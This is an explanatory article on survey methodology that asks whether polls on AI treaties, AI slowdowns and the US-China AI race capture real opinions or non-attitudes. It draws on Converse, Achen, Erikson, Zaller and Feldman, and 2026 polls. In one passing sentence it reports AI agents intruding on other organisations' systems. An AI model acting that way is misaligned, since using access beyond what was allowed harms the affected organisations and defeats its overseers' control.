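# Do polls on AI treaties and AI races measure real opinions?

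## What is a non-attitude, and why might AI treaty polls contain them?

AI foreign policy is how a country deals with other countries over artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly through treaties, joint limits on development, and competition for the lead. Pollsters now regularly ask the public about it, most often in the United States. Many of the answers favour restraint, which means slowing, limiting or pausing AI development, alone or by agreement with other countries. But survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will often answer a question even if they had no opinion on the matter before they were asked. Such an answer is called a non-attitude. A poll's percentages don't show how many of its answers are non-attitudes.

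### What pollsters ask

The simplest questions are about the pace of AI development. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% thought too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compared five differently worded national polls from the same year. The share who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%.

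Pollsters also ask how important it is for a country to lead in AI. In June 2026, 43% of adults told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, while 22% said it was not too important or not at all important (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Other questions are about whether countries should govern AI together, by treaty or otherwise. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and found general support for international governance.

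Another kind of question, the trade-off question, mentions a drawback of the policy, such as falling behind China. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025) in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter regulation that might make the country lose its lead. A majority still wanted the regulation, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The result was less clear in a Politico poll that September, reported by Goddard (2026) in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. In that poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split over slowing down if that might mean falling behind.

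Few respondents have ever had to decide what they think about AI treaties or AI races. The technology is new and hard to define. Dreksler and colleagues observed that "AI" can mean a chatbot, a driverless car or a face-recognition camera, and that even experts disagree about what counts. Many surveys nonetheless assume that respondents are familiar with it. The proposed agreement is usually hypothetical, with no text, inspectors or list of signatories. Its success also depends on a foreign government whose progress and intentions most people cannot observe. When Pew Research Center asked whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI, 36% said China, 12% the United States and 18% neither, while 33% were not sure.

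The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled Americans about a pause on AI research in April 2023. It warned that the topic was probably new to most respondents and that their answers might be "pseudo-opinions". The public has heard much more about AI since then, so this warning may apply less now. By October 2026, as Hendrix recounted, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems, the head of Anthropic had called for a slower pace, and President Trump had rejected a slowdown, citing China. But people can follow this news without considering whether their country should sign an AI treaty.

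### Attitudes, answers and the margin of error

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone defined an attitude as how strongly someone feels for or against something, such as a person, a slogan or an idea. Most researchers accept this definition, according to *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review for the US National Academy of Sciences. It is harder to say where attitudes end and non-attitudes begin. One respondent has no idea what an "AI treaty" would be and picks an answer blindly. Another understands the question but feels nothing about it. A third grasps the idea for the first time and reacts sincerely on the spot. None of them had an opinion beforehand, so all three answers are non-attitudes as defined above, but the sincere reaction carries some information about the person, unlike the blind pick. Smith concluded that the boundary is a gradient, running from no opinion through weak, changeable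 views to firm ones.

Most of the questions described above are closed, meaning that respondents choose from a list of answers. An open question lets people reply in their own words, and those with no opinion tend to reply vaguely or not at all. They can still answer a closed question by picking from the list.

The AP-NORC survey's margin of error, 2.9 percentage points, covers only sampling error, which is how far the result might differ from what the same questions would have produced if the pollsters had interviewed every adult. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives some answer, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 2,140 people and an even split, this is about 2.1 points. Published margins are often larger because weighting and sample design add uncertainty. Interviewing every adult would have reduced the margin to zero but would not have removed any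 non-attitudes from the results.

Suppose 40% of adults have an opinion on an AI treaty and favour it by four to one, while the other 60% have no opinion and answer for or against at random. The poll will show 62% in favour, but only about half of those people (32% of all adults) actually hold that view.

The same arithmetic limits how many people could have answered a lopsided poll at random, since random answers tend to split evenly. In the Fox News poll, where 8 in 10 chose caution, at most 40% of voters could have answered at random, even if all the others chose caution. But that limit holds only if people who improvise choose at random. Smith described experiments in which researchers asked about obscure or invented laws, and many respondents worked out an answer from clues in the wording. Voters choosing in a hurry could similarly have been drawn to the word "careful".

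### How Philip Converse found the problem

The classic evidence for non-attitudes came from a panel, a survey repeated with the same people. Pollsters tracking opinion over time more often use a repeated cross-section, asking the same question of a new sample each time. This method can track overall support, but not whether individuals change their answers. If 60% of people favour a treaty in both spring and autumn, it may be that nobody changed sides, or that 20% of people moved from support to opposition while another 20% moved the other way.

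In "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews that the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center conducted with a national panel of Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The interviewers made it easy to decline a question. They told people that they did not expect everyone to have an opinion, and in 1960 they asked whether respondents had one before asking what it was. Even so, the national totals hardly changed while many individual answers did. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance.

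Converse did not think all these people had changed their minds. Changes in one direction would have had to cancel changes in the other almost exactly. Real change also accumulates, so answers four years apart should have been less alike than answers two years apart, but in general they were not.

Converse proposed instead that the public consisted of two groups, one with fixed opinions and one answering at random. If 30 of 100 people have firm views and the other 70 guess between two sides, then in a second interview all 30 will repeat their answers, and about 35 of the guessers will do so by chance. The roughly 65 people who give the same answer twice therefore include both groups, while those who switch are all guessers.

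This gave Converse a prediction to test, and he chose the question of whether the government should "leave things like electric power and housing for private businessmen to handle". The issue was abstract and remote from most people's lives, and little had happened in those years to change the mind of anyone who had a view. The correlation between the 1956 and 1958 answers was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Converse then separated the people who had switched sides between those two interviews from those who had not, and looked at how well each group's 1958 answers predicted its 1960 answers.

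| Group, by answers in 1956 and 1958 | Predicted correlation, 1958 to 1960 | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 0.00 | 0.004 |
| Kept the same side | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The model fitted the answers to this question almost perfectly, and Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. Other questions fitted less well, which Converse put down to a small additional group whose views had truly changed. Converse's 1970 chapter "Attitudes and Non-Attitudes" gave the phenomenon its name. Several later researchers reanalysed the panel and attributed the results more to vague questions than to respondents who lacked opinions, so the 20% is better read as a strict model's estimate than as a count of people with real opinions.

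Answers were also generally less stable the further the subject lay from everyday life. Those about jobs and racial discrimination were comparatively stable, while those about foreign economic and military aid were unstable. A treaty on AI is, if anything, more remote than foreign aid was in 1958, which is probably the best single reason to suspect that polls about such a treaty contain non-attitudes. Party loyalty was far steadier than any view on policy, which Converse explained by the central place that familiar groups have in people's thinking. If feelings about China are similarly steady, people may answer questions about an AI race consistently for years, but their answers will reflect their feelings about China more than their views on AI.

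Converse found that the same person could have real opinions on some issues and none on others. People who had raised a controversy unprompted, in reply to open questions, gave much steadier answers on that controversy. One person might have firm views on race but none on foreign aid, and another the reverse.

### Not caring, not knowing and having no opinion

Sceptics of AI polling who say that people have no opinion on the issue are describing non-attitudes. They often conflate this with two separate complaints, that people do not care about the issue and that they know nothing about it.

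Salience is how much people care about an issue, meaning how much it is on their minds and affects their political choices, as distinct from which side they take. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, an estimated 51% of American adults supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it, while 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Much of that support must have come from people who seldom thought about the subject. Still, their answers were not purely random, because people who expected more harm from AI were more likely to support the pause.

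People can have an opinion on an issue without knowing the facts about it. Smith gives the example of a free-market conservative who opposes any rise in the minimum wage without knowing what the minimum wage is. The opinion rests on a principle, so learning the figure would not change it. Smith also cites a more worrying case, a 1970s Gallup poll in which 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced federal budget was, but only 3% knew both that the budget was in deficit and roughly by how much. Of those who called a balanced budget very important, 65% knew that the budget was unbalanced, compared with 85% of those who thought it unimportant. Smith suspected that some people had said "important" because it seemed the proper thing to say.

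Pew's question about leading the world in AI could also draw answers from people who have no opinion. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) offers "not sure" as an answer on which country is ahead, but not on how important it is to lead. Almost nobody skipped the question about leading, but that is weak evidence that almost everybody had a view, because respondents couldn't choose "not sure".

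People can also care about an issue, know a fair amount about it, and still not take a side. Smith describes a national survey on wind energy in the 1970s in which interviewers recorded the reason for each "don't know". About 45% came from people who were torn between the alternatives, and the rest from people with no opinion. Someone who fears both AI and a Chinese lead in it might well think hard about a treaty and still answer "don't know".

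### How researchers look for non-attitudes

A poll records a guess and a conviction the same way, so researchers look for differences by comparing answers across questions, groups or dates. They measure how much attention people pay to an issue and what they know about it. They offer a "don't know" or "not sure" option and see how many people choose it. They word a policy question differently for random halves of a sample, or follow it with a counter-argument, to see how much the answers shift. They also question the same people again months later, as the Michigan interviewers did, and check whether answers follow from a predisposition, meaning a stable general outlook such as willingness to cooperate with other countries. When there is a real treaty or ballot measure, they compare the polls with what voters and governments do.

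None of these tests is decisive alone. Someone may switch sides after hearing a counter-argument because the argument was good. Someone else may never have heard of an AI treaty and still give the same answer every time, because they have a long-held trust or distrust of international cooperation.

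## Why does the same person give different answers to the same question?

In January 1980, interviewers for the National Election Studies, a long-running American survey project, asked a panel whether it was important to "try very hard to get along with Russia" or a big mistake to try too hard. They asked the same people again in June. The totals barely changed, with 41% leaning towards cooperation in January and 43% in June. Yet only half the respondents gave the same kind of answer twice (cooperative, tough, in between or unsure), when about 30% could have done so by chance. About 13% crossed from one side to the other. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes this amount of switching as fairly typical. People asked about an AI treaty with China have to make a similar judgement about a rival power.

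Political scientists have explained why people change their answers in three ways. Philip Converse thought that most people who did so had no opinion and picked an answer at random. Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson replied that people do have opinions, but vague questions measure them badly. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman thought that people have a mixture of thoughts for and against, and answer from whichever ones come to mind. A finding that 62% of respondents favour an AI treaty would mean something different under each explanation.

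### Fixed opinions and coin tosses

Converse's two-group model, known as the "black-and-white" model, can be written as a formula. Suppose that a share s of the public has an opinion on an AI treaty, that a fraction h of those people support it, and that everyone else answers as if tossing a coin. A poll will then show:

support = s·h + (1 − s)/2

With s = 0.4 and h = 0.8, the formula gives 62%, as in the previous section's example. At a second interview, half of the coin-tossers will give the opposite answer, so (1 − s)/2, or 30%, of all respondents will switch.

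Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows what the guessing does to the result:

support − ½ = s × (h − ½)

In the example, support among opinion holders is 30 points above an even split, and the poll shows 40% of that, or 12 points. Random answers can shrink a majority in this way, but they can't create or reverse one. So if Converse's model is right, a poll with 62% in favour means that most people with an opinion are in favour, but it doesn't show how many people have one. Opinion holders could be 24% of the public, all in favour, or the entire public, split 62 to 38.

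A second interview removes that uncertainty. Doubling the share of people who switch answers gives the share of guessers, 60%, and s and h can then be calculated. But this works only if the model is true, and Converse's data fitted it closely on just one question.

### Real opinions and vague questions

Someone who would accept an AI treaty with inspections but reject one without them may give different answers when a pollster asks about "an international agreement on AI". They may say yes in spring and no in autumn because they pictured a different sort of agreement each time, even though their opinion hasn't changed. The difference between the two answers is measurement error, the part of an answer that comes from the question or the moment rather than the person's opinion. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) estimated that measurement error accounted for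 nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data.

Erikson (1979), in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*, reached a similar conclusion from the same interviews. A question's reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people rather than measurement error. The correlation between two interviews is roughly the question's reliability multiplied by the stability of people's opinions, so a low correlation could mean a poor question or changeable opinions. Three interviews can distinguish the two if the question is equally reliable each time. Suppose the correlation is 0.40 between neighbouring interviews and 0.38 between the first and the last. The correlation hardly falls even though opinions have had twice as long to change. Dividing 0.38 by 0.40 gives a stability of 0.95 per interval, and dividing 0.40 by 0.95 gives a reliability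 of about 0.42. In this example, opinions hardly changed, and more than half of the variation in answers was measurement error.

In Converse's Michigan panel, people's answers to the same question two years apart also correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5, according to Smith. Erikson estimated that the underlying opinions were more stable, with average stability of 0.87 over one two-year interval and 0.97 over the other.

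This method's weakness is that it counts all fluctuation in answers as error, including pure guesses. Erikson knew that guessing and measurement error overlapped. On Converse's question about electric power and housing, people without opinions seemed to choose the "pro" side with a probability of 0.586. Statistically, that probability is itself a position, so Erikson called "non-attitude" technically a misnomer. Zaller and Feldman objected instead to the term "measurement error", which they considered just another name for unexplained variation.

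An example shows how much the two explanations can overlap. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion on the treaty, 69% support it, and each answer has an 18% chance of contradicting the person's opinion. The table compares this with Converse's model, using the earlier numbers.

| | Fixed opinions and coin tosses | Fixed opinions and measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| People with a real opinion | 40% | 100% |
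| Support among those people | 80% | 69% |
| **Two interviews** | | |
| Support the treaty both times | 47% | 47% |
| Oppose it both times | 23% | 23% |
| Switch sides | 30% | 30% |
| Correlation between interviews | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| **Four interviews** | | |
| Same answer every time | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| Three answers one way, one the other | 30% | 42% |
| Two answers each way | 22.5% | 13.5% |

Most people in one of these publics have no opinion, while everybody in the other has one, but two interviews would not be enough for a researcher to tell them apart. Waiting longer between interviews would not help, because nobody in either public changes their mind, so the correlation between first and second answers is 0.36 whether the gap is two years or four.

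Interviewing the same people four times would help distinguish those who answer at random from those who have a real opinion but sometimes give an answer that doesn't match it. Random answers often split two and two, whereas someone with a real opinion is more likely to give one odd answer out of four than to split evenly.

### A mixture of thoughts

Zaller and Feldman rejected an assumption shared by both of these models, that a person with an opinion has a single fixed one. They assumed instead that most people have considerations on both sides of most issues, where a consideration is any thought or feeling that pushes a person towards one answer. People answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind. Which ones come to mind is partly a matter of chance, but anything a person has thought about recently is more likely to.

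If 80% of a person's thoughts about an AI treaty favour it, and only one comes to mind at each interview, the person will support the treaty 80% of the time and switch sides between two interviews 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If five thoughts come to mind and the person sides with the majority, support rises to 94% and switching falls to 11%, even though the mix of thoughts is the same. So the theory can explain why people who follow politics give steadier answers without assuming that everyone else has no opinion.

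To find out what people were thinking, Zaller and Feldman used a survey of 457 Americans in May 1987 and 360 in June. The questions were about guaranteed jobs, government services and aid to black Americans. Half of the respondents answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half said what each side of the question brought to mind before answering it. Coders recorded which side each remark favoured.

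Among people who explained their answers after giving them, between 36% and 48% showed some sign of mixed feelings, depending on the issue. Among those who talked about the issue before answering, about 75% did, partly because interviewers had prompted them to consider both sides. One respondent, a teacher, called in May for more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher didn't seem conflicted in either interview. This was typical, in that differences between people's remarks in May and June predicted whether they switched answers, but mixed remarks within one interview hardly did.

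The researchers also checked whether people with more consistent thoughts gave more consistent answers. On guaranteed jobs, 91% of those whose remarks all favoured the same side gave the same answer in both months, compared with 50% of those whose remarks were evenly balanced. The gap was similar on the other two issues. These figures probably overstate the support for the theory. Only seven people had evenly balanced remarks on jobs, and everyone in this group explained their answers after giving them, so they may have come up with reasons to justify what they had just said. The pattern was weaker among people who talked through the question before answering, who had no answer to justify yet. Zaller and Feldman blamed coding mistakes for much of the difference between the two groups.

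If unsteady answers come from hasty searches of memory, making people think first should steady them, but it didn't. Among the least politically aware, the correlation between May and June answers on guaranteed jobs was 0.45 for those who had to think first and 0.68 for those who answered straight away. The comparison was unfair, because interviewers offered only the second group the option of saying they had no interest in the issue. On average, 38% of the least aware people in that group gave no opinion, compared with 4% in the other, so those in that group who did answer probably had firmer views to begin with. Still, other experiments have also found that asking people for their reasons can make their answers less dependable.

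The theory does better at explaining why earlier questions affect later ones. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman recount, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% were willing when interviewers had first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. The question about Russia presumably made people think about fairness. People answering at random would have had no reason to change their answers, a point Smith made about context effects in general.

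Some opinions resist this sort of influence more than the theory allows. Kriesi and Sciarini's *Opinion Stability and Change*, which used three rounds of interviews around the 1999 Swiss federal elections, found that whether an opinion withstood change depended most on how settled it already was. Zaller later acknowledged that the model overlooked some attitudes that political leaders find harder to shape.

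### Which explanation fits best?

Hill and Kriesi (2001), in *Classification by Opinion-Changing Behavior*, had the four interviews needed for the comparison above. Between December 1993 and autumn 1995, Swiss researchers repeatedly asked the same people about six policies to reduce pollution from cars, such as speed limits, a carbon dioxide tax and car-free zones. For each policy, Hill and Kriesi estimated how many of the 669 people with complete answers belonged to each of three groups: opinion holders, who never changed sides; durable changers, who formed or changed an opinion once and kept the new one; and vacillators, who could move back and forth freely.

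| Group | Estimated share, across the six policies |
|---|---|
| Opinion holders | 37–58% |
| Vacillators | 39–58% |
| Durable changers | 2–8% |

Converse's model didn't include people who change their minds for good, so the durable changers are a useful addition. Because there were so few of them during nearly two years of public debate, the result supports the view that most switching isn't real persuasion.

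Hill and Kriesi then tested whether the vacillators were answering at random. On five of the six policies the vacillators favoured one side, which suggests they were not. On promoting electric vehicles, for example, about 70% of their answers were in favour and 24% against, while 90% of opinion holders were in favour. The exception was a large rise in the price of petrol, on which the vacillators split almost evenly, though Hill and Kriesi noted that this might have been their true balance of opinion. One would expect the lean on the other five policies if vacillators have mixed considerations and have heard the same public debate as everyone else.

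It is also what one would expect from people with real opinions answering a bad questionnaire. Hill and Kriesi argued against that explanation by pointing out that the vacillators' answers varied two to three times as much as the opinion holders', although everyone had answered the same questions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone who crossed sides could not count as an opinion holder, so part of the gap follows from the definitions. The pattern of answers over four interviews also does little to separate Zaller and Feldman's theory from its rivals. If people's mixtures of thoughts range smoothly from wholly against to wholly in favour, and each answer reflects a single thought, then about 18% of people in the earlier example would answer twice each way, which is about midway between the figures for coin tosses and measurement error.

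A better test is to compare well-informed people with everyone else. If vague questions are to blame, both groups should be nearly as unsteady. Early results favoured this view, and Erikson found slightly more error among the politically sophisticated. Converse replied that politicians seemed to manage well with the same questions. According to Smith, the American evidence for this was poor because Converse had interviewed the politicians only once and the questions were often different. But Converse also had repeated interviews from France, where politicians and the public had answered some identical questions, and the politicians' answers were much more stable.

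Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, argued that people's opinions stay steady when they know which positions go together politically, such as which party wants higher taxes on the rich, and that earlier researchers had measured the wrong kind of knowledge. They looked for American and British panels in which people had given their own position on an issue and also said where the parties or candidates stood. To reduce the number of lucky guesses, they counted people as knowing the positions only if those people put the two sides in the right order in both interviews. They also averaged answers to several questions into one score to cancel out some of the noise.

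In the American panel of 1972 to 1976, general political knowledge made little difference to how consistent people's answers were. The correlation between interviews was 0.57 for the least knowledgeable fifth and 0.67 for the most knowledgeable fifth. Knowing where the candidates stood made a large difference. The correlation was 0.36 for people who placed the candidates correctly on none of four economic issues and 0.88 for people who placed them correctly on all four. Across six such panels, the averages for these two groups were 0.34 and 0.82.

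Averaging more questions together hardly helped people who couldn't place anyone correctly. This is evidence against the measurement-error explanation, because if those people had firm opinions that bad questions obscured, averaging should have revealed them.

Freeder and colleagues found evidence that people who know where the parties stand don't give steadier answers simply because they understand the questions better. On most issues, people who knew the positions but disagreed with their own party were also unsteady, though better understanding should have steadied them as much as it did the people who agreed. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on a typical issue. That is close to the 40% in the worked example, although they did not assume that everyone else was guessing at random. The results suggest that most of the instability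 comes from people's opinions rather than the questions. They don't show whether unsteady people have no opinion or several conflicting ones, but the evidence from the Swiss vacillators and the 1987 remarks supports Zaller and Feldman's view that they have several.

Most of the issues in those panels were economic, and parties had argued about them for decades. But on some issues, such as abortion, even people who couldn't place the parties gave fairly steady answers. Parties haven't argued about an AI treaty for decades as they have about taxes, and it isn't a familiar moral question like abortion. If the parties take clear and opposite sides on it, more people's answers should become steady, but many of those people will be following their party.

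### What to expect from AI treaty polls

If Converse was right, guesses move the result of a poll on an AI treaty closer to an even split, but less so as more people form opinions. Suppose the share of people with an opinion doubles from 40% to 80%, and four in five of them still favour the treaty. Measured support will rise from 62% to 74%, although nobody who had an opinion has changed it. A pollster could easily mistake this for a swing towards restraint. The Swiss results suggest that the guesses aren't evenly split, because people whose answers change usually lean one way. If the 60% without firm views lean towards the treaty by 70 to 30, measured support will be 74% from the start.

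Measurement error also pulls a poll towards the middle. In the example with two publics, 69% truly supported the treaty but only 62% said so. If measurement error were the main problem, pollsters could fix much of it by asking more precise questions (which systems, which countries, what inspections) and combining several into one scale. Everyone's answers should then become steadier, but Freeder and colleagues' results suggest that this would happen mostly among people who already know the political landscape.

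Zaller and Feldman's theory implies that a poll's result will depend heavily on what the question brings to mind, not that it will be pulled towards 50%. Suppose a respondent has three thoughts in favour of a treaty and two against, and answers from one of them at random. The chance of a "yes" is 60%. If the wording adds two thoughts about falling behind China, it drops to 43%. If it adds two about losing control of AI instead, it rises to 71%. Wording had a similar effect in American polls on the wars in Korea and Vietnam, where support for American involvement was higher when the question mentioned communism. In the September 2026 Politico poll, respondents split over slowing AI down if that might mean falling behind. The split could therefore reflect a real conflict between two fears, but it could equally reflect guessing, and a single poll can't show which.

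On this theory, a poll result of 62% in favour of a treaty would mean that 62% of people favoured it on balance when the pollster called, and a different 62% might favour it next month. Zaller and Feldman thought such a figure was still a meaningful measure of the balance of considerations among the public.

Caring about an issue may not protect people from these effects. In experiments that Zaller and Feldman cite, earlier questions swayed only people who both had mixed feelings about an issue and said it was very important to them. Their answers moved by 19 percentage points on average, with the largest shifts on defence spending (36 points) and aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua (34 points). A voter who worries a great deal about both uncontrolled AI and a Chinese lead in AI would fit that description.

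## How much do people think and know about AI foreign policy?

People who have thought about an issue and know something about it are less likely to make up an answer when a pollster calls, so attention and knowledge are natural places to start looking for non-attitudes. Attention to AI is hard to measure. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of American adults from July 2026. Only 2% named AI or technology as the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about, yet 49% said they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy.

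### Four measures of salience

Pollsters measure salience in four main ways. They ask people to name the most important issue in their own words, pick one or a few issues from a list, rate each issue separately, or rank many issues against each other.

Pew Research Center asked about the same issues in three ways in 2026. In July it asked half the sample an open question about candidates and gave the other half the same question with a list of answers. In the autumn it asked registered voters how important each issue was to their vote. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports the autumn results.

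| Issue | Named it unprompted (July) | Picked it from a list (July) | Rated it "very important" (autumn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27% | 47% | 84% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% | 59% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% | 68% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% | 57% |
| Education | 1% | 5% | 62% |

The July figures are for all adults and the autumn ones are for registered voters, but that difference can't explain gaps this large. Someone could use these polls to argue that either 1% or 62% of Americans care about education.

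An open question captures only the first thing that comes to mind, and many people can't think of anything. In July, 27% of those asked the open version gave no answer or said they didn't know, while only 2% of those given a list didn't answer. Low figures are therefore normal for open questions. AI got 2%, the same as crime and more than education or the environment, although its category also included technology in general.

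A list reminds people of issues they might have forgotten, but only the ones the pollster included. Pew's list had no AI option, so people had to write it in under "other", and at most 3% did. In February, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) offered likely voters eight issues, including the economy and climate change but not AI. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) first offered AI in May, when 1% of likely voters in closely fought districts chose it as the top priority for Congress.

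Ratings produce much higher figures because people can call every issue important. The figures also depend on how the answer is worded. In a Pew poll, 84% of registered voters called the economy "very important", but in a Gallup poll that autumn, only 50% of Americans called it "extremely important", according to *美国选民对中期选举关注度创历史新高* (2026), a brief on the Chinese news site 每经网.

Mentioning AI may also add to people's worries. In a March 2026 survey, 52% of Americans said they were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned about this happening because of AI. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the first figure should have been at least as high as the second. The survey appears in *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a presentation by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests which political messages help Democrats.

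A ranking makes people weigh issues against each other, but it doesn't show how much more important they consider one than the next. An issue's position also depends on how finely the pollster divides the others. If a list has separate entries for wages, taxes, jobs and rents, four economic issues can rank above AI instead of one.

Open questions and importance ratings can rank two publics differently by how much they care about AI. Suppose AI is the fourth most important issue for every voter in the first public. Nobody will name it in an open question or choose it as one of their top two issues, but everybody may rate it "very important". In the second public, 5% of voters care about AI above everything else and the rest don't care at all, so 5% will name it in an open question and 5% will rate it "very important". The second public therefore appears to care more about AI in the open question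 and less in the ratings. A politician might focus more on the second public, because 5% of its voters could base their vote on AI alone.

### AI's place in the 2026 polls

Early in 2026, Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance to Americans, though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. These findings are consistent, since a big rise is easier from a low starting point.

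Senior congressional staff didn't expect AI to matter much in the midterm elections either. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), they chose the three issues they thought would be most important to voters in November. In the April edition, 6% chose AI or data centres, 23% national security or foreign policy, and 93% inflation and the cost of living.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity to extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction was likely and did not rank AI as important.

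Voters who left AI out of their top two priorities may still care about it, since they might have put it third. But the figures suggest that fear of extinction had little to do with whether people prioritised AI. Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and rounding could explain the difference. The same figures imply that about two-thirds of the people who prioritised AI didn't think extinction was likely, so they presumably had other reasons.

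Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thought that the danger would stay theoretical for voters until they saw AI's effects in their own lives. Jain compared this with abortion, where polls had shown that ending the constitutional right would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. Some people may also have improvised their answers about extinction. Someone who has never considered the question may say "likely" because it sounds alarming or because they saw a film about it, and such an answer would have little effect on their priorities. We can't tell from the poll which explanation is right, and each could be true of different people.

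Pew found similar priorities when it asked an open question in July. According to Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026), 29% of registered voters named an economic issue, while fewer than 4% named AI, too few for it to be listed among the leading answers.

### Did the autumn of 2026 change this?

The news that autumn gave people plenty of reasons to think about AI and foreign policy. In September the United States and China announced they would hold talks on AI, and by October the break-ins by AI agents and the dispute over a slowdown were in the news too. Americans were also following politics unusually closely. In Gallup's October poll, 56% said they had given "quite a lot" of thought to the midterms, the highest figure Gallup had recorded.

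Even so, familiar issues ranked highest. The economy led Pew's ratings, and the future of democracy came second at 73%. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were the top three of the 11 issues in Gallup's poll. Shortly before the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well above AI.

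The election polls on 3 November gave similar results. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. The other 3 in 10 or so were split among healthcare, immigration, the Iran war, AI and everything else. The survey covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, so sampling error can't have hidden a large group who put AI first. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that NBC's exit polls also found voters were most concerned about economic issues.

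The share of people naming AI in Pew's open question could still have doubled from 2% to 4% while the economy dominated the headlines. Repeating that question would reveal a rise of that size, because the sampling error on the 2% figure was less than one percentage point. Comparing the July question with the November polls can't, because the wording and the people surveyed differed. The election also came too early to show any effect of the talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, who discussed AI in Shenzhen later in November.

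Some worries about AI were clearly growing, but they were about domestic issues. In a September poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, also described wider unease about the local effects of data centres, which house the computers that run AI.

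### Data centres and jobs, or treaties and rivals?

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community. In Ohio's Senate race, where data centres were a campaign issue, opponents of a local data centre voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, who won (CBS News, 2026).

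These voters don't necessarily support restraint on AI, because a person can oppose a data centre over its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills and have no objection to AI itself. In an October CNBC poll, nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% favoured a pause. Only 29% would support a data centre within 10 miles of their home, and 40% would oppose it. So at least a quarter of this group wanted development to continue but wouldn't support a data centre nearby. Across the whole electorate, 63% didn't want one nearby and 13% would support one, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

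Some people do connect AI with foreign policy. Ramakrishnan and Sanders interviewed a 30-year-old Republican in Virginia who said data centres could help keep the United States competitive with other nations, but worried about how much electricity they used. Zaller and Feldman described this sort of mixture of views, so this person's answer about slowing AI down might depend on whether China or electricity had just come up.

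Polls on AI can also pick up worries about jobs. In Blue Rose Research's March survey, 79% of Americans were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI. When the firm asked what the government's priority should be, 58% chose helping those workers, even if it limited technology companies' profits, and 20% chose incentives for companies to innovate so that America could outcompete the rest of the world. The second option also mentioned companies profiting "while eliminating jobs in the US", which probably put people off, so the 20% is a poor measure of how many people care about the AI race.

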